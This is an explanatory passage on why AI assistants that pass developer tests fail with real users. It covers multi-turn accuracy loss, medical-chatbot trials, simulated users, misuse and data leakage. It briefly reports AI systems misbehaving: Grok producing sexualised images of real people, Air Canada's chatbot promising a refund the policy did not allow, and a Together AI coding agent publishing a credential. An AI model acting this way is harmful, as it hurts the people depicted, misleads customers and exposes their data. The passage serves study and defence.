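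The results still varied between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and the one in Cleveland at 35. If Michigan had used Cleveland's setting, it would have missed more cases. Between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on the site. The study's definition of sepsis may also have helped the new version. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and the study at the four health systems used the same definition to decide who had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

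### Rewording, typing errors and other languages

A language model has seen far more varied text than the sepsis model has seen patients, so one might expect it to cope better with unfamiliar inputs. Stronger models do largely cope with simple rewording. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, researchers broke 600 instructions into short statements and, in one condition, gave a model all the statements at once as a list. The list reworded the original instruction but kept the same information, and the 15 models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average. Three of the smaller models kept 86% to 92%, while several of the strongest lost almost nothing.

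These were mostly single tasks, such as writing a function or solving an arithmetic problem. Agents that take many actions can be more sensitive, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they paraphrased instructions. The shop's assistant is closer to one of these agents.

D'Amour and colleagues cite 2020 research in which misspelling a word or substituting an irrelevant one could change the output of earlier language systems. Those systems came before modern chatbots, so their error rates can't be used to estimate current ones. The shop could treat misspelt messages and messages in Portuguese as separate types, each with its own share and failure rate. Its test set, written in careful English, probably gives almost no information about either type.

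### Requests spread over several turns

Accuracy falls much further when users give information a little at a time. A colleague testing the shop's assistant might write, "I'd like a refund to my card for the dented kettle in my last order." A customer might start with "I want to send something back", mention the kettle in the next message, and say only in the fourth that they won't accept a voucher.

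*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* simulated this by having one language model play a user who revealed at most one of the short statements per turn. The models being tested received the same information as before, but their performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. All 15 got worse, from small free models to the best of early 2025. Performance fell little when the same statements were given together in a single list, so the wording cannot explain most of the loss.

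The researchers ran each conversation ten times and measured both how well a model did on a good run and how much its scores varied. The 90th-percentile score, their measure of a good run, fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A colleague who does only one or two trial runs could therefore easily miss the problem.

Models often answered before they had the full request and guessed the missing details. Their later replies relied too heavily on the earlier ones, even after the user had supplied information that contradicted the guesses. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the information over just two turns made the results much less reliable.

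The simulated users were unrealistic in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Real people often give several details at once, which should make the task easier. They also change their minds, wander off the subject and leave out essential facts, while the simulated users eventually supplied everything. The scoring was also generous. The conference version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* explains that a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation. In real use, an early mistake still matters, as when a shop pays the wrong refund in the second turn. The researchers think the real losses are probably larger than the ones they measured.

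Newer models still lose accuracy, though less than older ones. Philippe Laban, who led the study, and his team later retested models from GPT-5 onward. The drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested old and new models together in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, which allows a fairer comparison between generations. Spreading the request over several turns lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137. Grok 4.5 scored highest when given the whole request at once, but its score fell more than Luna's when the request came in pieces, so the shop could not have picked the steadier model from single-message scores. The drops were relatively large on tasks that required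 calls to software tools, which make up most of the refund assistant's work.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected the answer in 303 of 595 failed conversations but made it wrong in 195 of 1,329 successful ones. Results for tool calls improved considerably, while results for programming got worse. Some of the changes probably came from rerunning the model, since repeated runs did not always agree, but a separate check on one model showed a gain beyond what rerunning alone produced. Earlier replies evidently cause some of the failures, but deleting them all will also remove some that help.

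Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the model can do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since later replies would repeat a wrong guess about what the customer wants. Training seems able to remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to reproduce, over several turns, the answers they gave when they had all the information at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

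Evidence from other tasks is mixed:

- **Medical questions.** *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost more points but stayed ahead. The follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder, so the length of the conversation need not explain the whole drop.
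- **Recalling earlier evidence.** *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as its state changed. GPT-5 was nearly stable, while the open models, which anyone can download, lost between 43% and 100%.
- **Searching documents.** *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that giving a model a document search improved its answers but did not remove the multi-turn loss. Splitting up a question also changed which documents the search returned, even though the meaning was the same.

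On balance, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning now has little effect on the accuracy of strong models on simple tasks. The loss of accuracy in conversations with several turns has shrunk more slowly and unevenly, so a team would have to measure it for its own model and task.

Repeating all the user's information in a final message can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, this raised GPT-4o's score on four kinds of task from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the model got the full instruction at the start. The researchers call the method unrealistic because a developer doesn't normally know which message will be the last, but the refund shop could easily try it just before the assistant pays.

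### Changes after launch

Even a test set that matches the first month's requests can go out of date. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the Epic model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Nobody had changed the model, but daily alerts rose by 43% even as the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients who triggered an alert went from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

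The model can change too. A company that rents a language model from a supplier may have to move to a new version, and a better average score does not guarantee better results for that company. Suppose an update halves the refund assistant's failure rate on ambiguous requests but makes it careless with plain ones:

| | Plain requests that fail | Ambiguous requests that fail | Overall, if 5% are ambiguous | Overall, if 40% are ambiguous |
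|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.1% | 10% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| After the update | 1% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The update helps a shop with many ambiguous requests and doubles the failure rate of a shop with few. The 200 clean tests were run on the old version, so either shop would have to run them again. Vinay notes that teams also cause such changes when they try to save money, for instance by sending some requests to a weaker model or cutting long conversations short. These measures can make answers worse without setting off any alert.

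Many businesses change their policies more often than their models, and each change can make old test answers wrong. When the shop shortens its return window, every old test that expects a refund on day 20 will fail an assistant that correctly applies the new rule and pass one that still follows the old rule.

Finally, people adapt to the system. Some of this helps the shop, as when regular customers learn to put the order number in the first message. But adaptation can also distort the measurements a team uses to check the system. In their study of sepsis alerts, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as a case only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a case, which makes the alert look correct. They found that sepsis rates had stayed close to historical levels at all four health systems,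 which suggests that the effect was small there.

The refund shop could create the same problem if it judged its assistant by how often clerks overturn its decisions. As the clerks come to trust the assistant, they will check fewer of its decisions and so overturn fewer, whether or not the assistant has improved.

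## What do real people do that testers did not?

People who test an assistant usually know what information it needs and what a good answer looks like, but members of the public often know neither. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models did on the same medical problems when given them directly and when members of the public used the models for help. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

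### The Oxford trial

The researchers, several of them at the University of Oxford, asked three doctors to write ten scenarios from everyday life, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without seeing those answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

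A total of 1,298 UK adults took part between August and October 2024, in groups that reflected the national population. Each person read one or two scenarios and said which service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

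The researchers also tested the models alone, giving them the full text of each scenario and the two questions. The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time.

Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, who used a search engine. Guessing would have scored 20%. The control group was significantly better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers named a relevant condition, those odds imply that slightly under half of the control group's did. The chatbot itself would have been right about 95% of the time if it had been given the whole story.

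### Where the right answers went

The researchers also checked how often a model mentioned a relevant condition at any point in its conversation with a participant. This separates the loss that occurred before the model answered from the loss that occurred after.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
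| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The models' average score fell from about 95% to 69% because they were working from what participants told them. The participants' own answers scored below 34.5%, so the larger loss came after the model had mentioned something correct. Test scores may also mislead anyone choosing a model. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, although the differences between the models in conversation are small enough to be chance.

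To see what information participants failed to give the model, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but the other nine apparently never did. One participant withheld information on purpose, to test whether the model's suggestions were right.

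People who don't know which symptoms matter can easily leave some out. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 9 of 15 people who tried a chatbot for health questions had trouble deciding how to begin and which details to give. One of them used AI most of the time and still wondered whether to type a few symptoms or a whole medical history. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analysed health conversations from large collections of real chats, also found that users omitted context. Some asked leading questions that could push a chatbot into agreeing with them. Participants in the Oxford trial similarly asked whether a symptom could be "related to stress", which invites a yes or no and makes the model less likely to mention anything else.

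The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the scenario. Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In the worst example, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. According to Bean and colleagues, a detail such as whether the headache had developed "suddenly" could change the answer dramatically.

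Participants lost correct suggestions largely when choosing which ones to list. A model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of them were correct. Participants ended up listing 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A doctor reading the same conversation might have seen at once which suggestion mattered, and a doctor is the kind of person a company would ask to test a medical chatbot.

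Something similar could happen at the refund shop. Suppose the assistant offers a customer a replacement, a voucher or a refund, and explains that accepting the voucher cancels the right to a refund. A colleague who helped write the policy will pick the refund. Some customers will take the voucher and complain later, even though everything the assistant wrote was correct.

### Simulated users are too easy

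Testing with real participants is slow and expensive, so many teams simulate users with a second language model. Bean and colleagues also did this, using GPT-4o to simulate patients with no medical knowledge. They gave it the same scenarios as the real participants and let it consult the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

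The simulation inflated the average score and barely showed which scenarios were hard. For each model, the researchers plotted the real participants' scores on the ten scenarios against the simulated ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error, and for naming conditions they were zero or slightly negative. The simulated patients also varied little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

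Exam questions did not predict real users' results any better. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical test. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these while people using it scored below 20%.

Medicine may be an unusually hard case, since patients have to describe things they do not understand. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the comparison on customer service, which is much closer to the refund assistant. They hired 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, where a language model normally plays that role. They kept the agent the same and compared the people with 31 simulated customers.

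The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people pushed back. The researchers scored resemblance to real users on a scale from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of real people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly below the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

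How much the agent's success rate changed depended heavily on the simulator. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from the rate with real people by about 10 percentage points on average, hardly more than the 8-point difference between one group of people and another. With GPT-5.1, the difference was 17 points. A careful choice of simulator can therefore bring the success rate close to the human one, even if the conversations read nothing like real ones. The people in the study were hired to act as customers from written instructions and had no money at stake, so an airline's actual customers probably differ from the simulated ones even more than they did.

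### Newer models, and assistants that ask questions

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better. The scenarios were also scripted, so participants had to describe somebody else's headache from a text that included irrelevant facts about diet and smoking. A person with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the script doesn't cover, but may also be frightened and in a hurry, so it is hard to say which way the scripting biases the result.

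An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* called the comparison with the models alone "somewhat misleading", because people experienced with language models had probably written those queries. This is a fair criticism of the 94.9%, which no ordinary user should expect to get, but it does not affect the comparison with the control group. It is also close to the researchers' own conclusion that developers write easier queries than users do.

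If patients don't know what to say, an assistant could ask them questions, as doctors do when they take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the patients' difficulty the "preformulation gap" and cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the one finally accepted.

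Google's *SymptomAI* study (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to discuss their own symptoms with one of five agents. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information by asking either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the agent chose itself. The researchers counted a conversation as a success if the agent's five possible diagnoses included the one that the user reported getting from a clinician. The four questioning agents were 27.57% more accurate on average than the ordinary one. The standard questions and the agent's own questions worked about equally well.

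These users had real symptoms, which answers one objection to the Oxford trial. However, only 1,228 of them reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have known it before they started the chat. The study also scored the agent's list of diagnoses without measuring what users concluded from it. It therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what is lost when users describe their symptoms, but none about what is lost when they interpret the agent's answer, which was the larger loss at Oxford. A list of five diagnoses could even make it harder for users to choose the right one.

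Evidence from other recent work is thinner:

- In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study with 130 people, users preferred an agent that asked for context to the model it was built from. People can prefer an assistant without making better decisions with it.
- Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six. There was no comparison group. By the rule of three, 98 chats without a stop are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
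- Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the most direct follow-up. It compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared.

Tests without human users have found failures in the newest models, but the format of a test can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave it 60 written cases in 16 variations each. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave five recent models the same cases in a constrained format and a more natural one.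 They got 63.6% right in the constrained format and 70.1% in the natural one. One of the constrained prompts told the model to choose a single letter even if it would normally ask a question first, which ruled out asking questions, the behaviour that helped most in Google's study.

The first half of the gap therefore looks fixable, since asking users questions recovers much of what they leave out. It is still unknown whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine, and only a trial that scores people's decisions can settle this.

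### Uses outside the plan

Participants in the Oxford trial did the task the researchers had set, but after release users also choose the task. Some use the system in good faith for something outside its intended purpose, as when a customer asks the refund assistant whether a kettle is safe for making up baby formula. Some use it as intended but rely on its answers more than its makers expected, for example by throwing away a receipt because the assistant wrote that the refund was settled. Others misuse it, which means using its normal functions for a harmful purpose its makers did not intend. For example, a man who knows his former partner's name and email address might ask the assistant where her latest parcel is going.

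This kind of misuse differs from an attack, in which someone tries to make the system break its own rules. The assistant breaks no rules when it looks up orders and tells the former partner where they are. It is working as its developers intended, and the person harmed is not in the conversation.

Records of real conversations show how widely honest use varies. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered the public free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the chats, and collected a million conversations in dozens of languages. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of the users' messages as toxic. The service was free and anonymous, so it probably attracted more toxic messages than a shop's chatbot would, but a test set that a team writes at work is likely to contain none.

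Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) used a language model to group a million conversations with its Claude chatbot, without staff having to read them. Programming was the most common use. Smaller groups covered interpreting dreams, analysing football matches and preparing for disasters, which a team would probably not have listed as requirements.

ChatGPT's users behave differently again. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports OpenAI's figures for 2025, which show that 70% of use was unrelated to work. People wanted advice in 49% of queries and wanted the chatbot to produce something in 40%. The two general-purpose chatbots can do much the same things but had quite different mixes of requests, so a team can't safely use another product's logs to predict how people will use its own.

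Health is probably the most important of these unplanned uses. According to the same paper on eye emergencies, developers did not design most generative AI applications for medicine. Yet Bean and colleagues cite surveys showing that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that up to one in five queries to conversational AI concerns medical knowledge. OpenAI responded by building a product for this use. A developer who had written "not for medical advice" in the terms of service would have correctly stated the intended use but not how people actually used the product.

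These studies show that a short list of intended tasks would leave out a large part of what people do. None of them recorded what the designers had expected, so we can't tell from them how wrong those expectations were.

### An ordinary question to an airline

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024, involved an ordinary use of a chatbot. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

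The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt should have read it. It also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told a customer. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it held the airline responsible for its whole website. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

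The decision does not explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place around the time ChatGPT first came out, so the chatbot may well have been an older kind of program, and somebody may have written the wrong sentence into it. The effect on the customer is the same either way. A language model can produce the same failure without anyone writing the sentence, which makes the error harder to find by reading the chatbot's script.

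The sum was small for an airline but large compared with the value of answering one question automatically. If the refund assistant made one such promise in every 1,000 conversations, 50 customers a month would have a similar claim against the shop. The 200 tests would not have caught these promises, because the developers don't count them as failures.

### Photographs of real people

Misuse can be widespread. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to show women in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Grok produced the images and often posted them publicly under the original picture.

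The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images on X in 11 days from 29 December, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period. Its definition of "sexualised" was broad enough to include swimwear, and it did not establish how many of the images began as photographs of real people who had not consented. The number of victims is therefore uncertain, though it would be large even if only a small fraction of the images were made from such photographs.

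By this count, roughly two-thirds of all the images were sexualised. The calculations for rare failures don't apply to a use this common. Anyone who looked at five random images would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one that was sexualised.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in public replies to Grok. That reduced the number of people who could make such images but did not change what the tool would do. On 14 January, the company announced that it would block edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, had opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general was also investigating. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

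### Which of these uses could the makers have foreseen?

Most of the uses that caused trouble here had an obvious precedent, although it is easier to call them foreseeable afterwards. People looked up their symptoms online long before chatbots existed. *Towards Better Health Conversations* cites a survey in which 58.5% of American adults had used the internet for health information. Air Canada had a page on bereavement fares because passengers ask about them. Websites that "undress" photographs had existed for years before X gave its users an editing tool, and The Verge had already reported in August 2025 that Grok's video generator produced nude footage of Taylor Swift. A full list of what people might do with a general-purpose chatbot would run to thousands of entries, and most of them, like the dream interpretation, would not be worth a test.

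A team can often predict broadly how people will use a product from what they did with older ones, and tools can help it imagine the harms. The details are much harder to predict. Few teams would have tested whether mentioning Saudi Arabia causes a model to make mistakes, or guessed that participants would choose among its suggestions almost at random.

Finding such details takes real users, though not necessarily many. Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people to measure the size of the effect, but they saw users omit symptoms in 16 of the 30 conversations they read. At that rate, a developer who watched five strangers use the chatbot would have had about a 98% chance of seeing this at least once.

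## What goes wrong when real data replaces test data?

If the shop watched five strangers try its refund assistant on made-up orders, it would learn a lot about how people write to the assistant but almost nothing about what happens to customers' records. Many data failures happen outside the conversation, in a log file or on another company's server. Testers rarely check those places, and they have little reason to when the records are made up.

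Suppose that after release a customer called Ana buys a bed rail and a raised toilet seat. Her record holds her name, address, phone number and order history, and a delivery note in which she says she will be in hospital until Friday and asks the courier to leave the parcel in the porch. A burglar could use that note, and Ana may not want her employer to see the order. The most similar record in the test data is for Test Customer 17, who has a made-up address and once bought a kettle.

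### What one test account cannot reveal

The assistant's lookup tool takes an order number and returns the order. It should also check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. If the developers forget that check, the tool still works when colleagues ask about their own made-up orders. The fault appears only when someone signs in as one customer and asks for another's order, which nobody can do with a single test account.

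*Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025) describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an administrators' page for the chatbot that screened job applicants for McDonald's, built by Paradox.ai. They typed "123456" as both username and password, which logged them in to an account for a test restaurant. By changing the number that identified an applicant, they could then read other people's chats and contact details. The applicant numbers ran to about 64 million.

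Developers also tend to build with full access, because a database key that opens everything is quicker to set up than a limited one. Nobody notices the difference while the database holds 40 made-up orders, but after release the same key opens every customer's record. The alternative is least privilege, which gives a system only the data and powers its task needs. If the database itself returned only the signed-in customer's orders, a missing check in the lookup tool would matter much less.

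Some teams test on copies of real records with the names removed, which is more realistic but less safe than it sounds. MITRE notes that existing methods of anonymising data have proved ineffective. Ana's neighbours would still recognise her from the bed rail, the porch and the week in hospital.

### From the shop to the model provider

When Ana asks for a refund, the shop's software copies her record into the prompt and sends it to the company that runs the language model. Many systems resend the whole conversation at every turn, so a five-turn chat can send her address five times. A refund form needs only the order number and a reason, but the assistant also gets the delivery note because the developers could not predict which details would help.

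The prompt may also pass through more companies than the shop realises. Many developers use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests for hundreds of models to the providers that run them. iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026) explains that the traffic is encrypted between companies, but each one has to decrypt it to read it and pass it on. So every company on the route can see Ana's whole record.

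In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), chief research officer of the security firm Dragos, reports that the firm tested these routes by putting fake secrets into about two million prompts. It found three breached providers, as well as companies that ignored customers' privacy settings. Dragos was reporting its own work, and it sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks, but its method is convincing.

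From July to November 2026, Dragos sent prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained secrets that appeared nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or a working key to an empty account at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. If anyone opened the link or tried the key, Dragos knew that someone had read that prompt, and which provider and privacy setting were involved. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the researchers also traced the routes that requests took by sending slightly broken ones, which made each company on the way wrap its own error message around the one from the next company. They traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they could not identify.

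Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. One key that Dragos planted on 21 October was in use the next day and still in use three weeks later (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

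In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider does not routinely store a prompt after processing it. The flag gives no protection if attackers copy traffic as it arrives. Dragos thinks this happened in the largest breach, because some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran.

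Other data leaked through resellers, without a break-in. One open marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers logged the requests and read them. One person in France, on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's servers. Dragos also found a router whose operator was sending some traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator said it had since stopped.

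China's Ministry of State Security had already warned developers in June that grey-market relay services for foreign models could leak or trade their data (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

Between July and October, systems at one Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. The systems also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resold the lab's models. Dragos did not name the lab in its post, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified it as MiniMax.

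### How the providers replied

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these steps were only precautions. OpenRouter had notified all customers who might be affected, and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither company has named its three providers, so it is unclear whether they are the same ones.

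MiniMax replied two days later. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some. It switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from these link visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

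A monitor that checks links could account for some of this evidence. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the rest must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the full prompt was stored, but a stored list of links would have been enough. iMagazine also reports attempts to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, and these attempts are harder to attribute to a link monitor.

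Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers more bluntly to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed and to revoke it. That works for passwords, but not for personal data such as Ana's address.

The experiment doesn't reveal how likely any given provider is to leak. Three breaches is a count, and turning it into a rate would take a representative sample of providers. It also probably missed some thefts, because the alarm goes off only when someone uses a secret. A thief who copied prompts to collect names and addresses, and never tried a key, would have been invisible. (A company can plant the same kind of fake secret in its own data as an alarm.)

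Perhaps the most useful finding for the shop is how little a privacy setting covers. By default, OpenRouter allows providers that may store data. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. A developer who accepted the defaults for a weekend prototype probably wouldn't revisit them before release, because changing them doesn't affect the test score.

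### Logs and other stored copies

Developers log prompts so that when the assistant makes a mistake, such as refunding the wrong amount, they can check the input it received. A prototype's log contains test data, so it can be kept in a shared folder that the whole team can search. After release, the log contains real customer data, but it usually has weaker protection than the customer database and no rule about when to delete anything.

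The company 302.ai, which resells access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, left a store of this kind open to the public. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files there, including more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Some of the logs contained dates of birth and home addresses. Some came from the customer-support chatbot of a well-known maker of sex dolls, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. The researchers thought the exposure was an accident and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files. 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted the company.

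Stored prompts can also become test data. Together AI, which runs models for other companies, collected samples of customers' prompts in June and July 2026 to test its software, and kept them in a private repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository. An outsider downloaded the samples and tried the secrets in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Five of those secrets were decoys that security researchers had planted. Together AI said it had authorisation to collect the samples. The engineers who used them presumably thought of them as test inputs rather than as customers' private messages.

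The refund shop will also be tempted to copy its old customer emails into its test set. If it does, everyone who can open the test set can read about Ana's operation.

### Retrieval that ignores permissions

An assistant often needs documents that do not fit in its instructions, so retrieval software searches a collection for passages related to the user's message and adds the best matches to the prompt. Because the search ranks passages by relevance, it can select some that the user has no right to see. The software therefore has to check permissions before it adds anything.

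Suppose the shop lets its assistant search the clerks' notes, and one note on Ana's file reads "third refund this year, possible fraud". In testing, everyone who used the assistant was allowed to read the notes. Customers aren't, but if Ana asks about a refund, the search will find the note because it closely matches her question. The developers could instruct the model not to reveal such notes, which would usually work, but the model can't reveal a note that never enters the prompt.

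Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files, had a failure of this type. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing it. In January 2026, Microsoft discovered that Copilot was summarising labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies, as BleepingComputer reported in *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails* (2026). Microsoft blamed a code error and began rolling out a fix in early February.

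Microsoft also pointed out that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. The emails were in the user's own folders, so this was a milder failure than showing Ana's order to a stranger. But the companies had set the policy to keep certain text out of the AI system altogether. It failed without any visible sign, and a customer who tested it on an email in the inbox would have seen it work.

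### Memory, and two customers at once

Some assistants keep facts from one conversation to use in later ones. The shop might turn this on so that returning customers do not have to repeat themselves. In March, Ana mentions her operation. In June she asks the assistant to draft a complaint to the courier, and the draft explains that she was in hospital. Once she sends it, the courier knows something she had told only the shop, even though nobody broke into the system.

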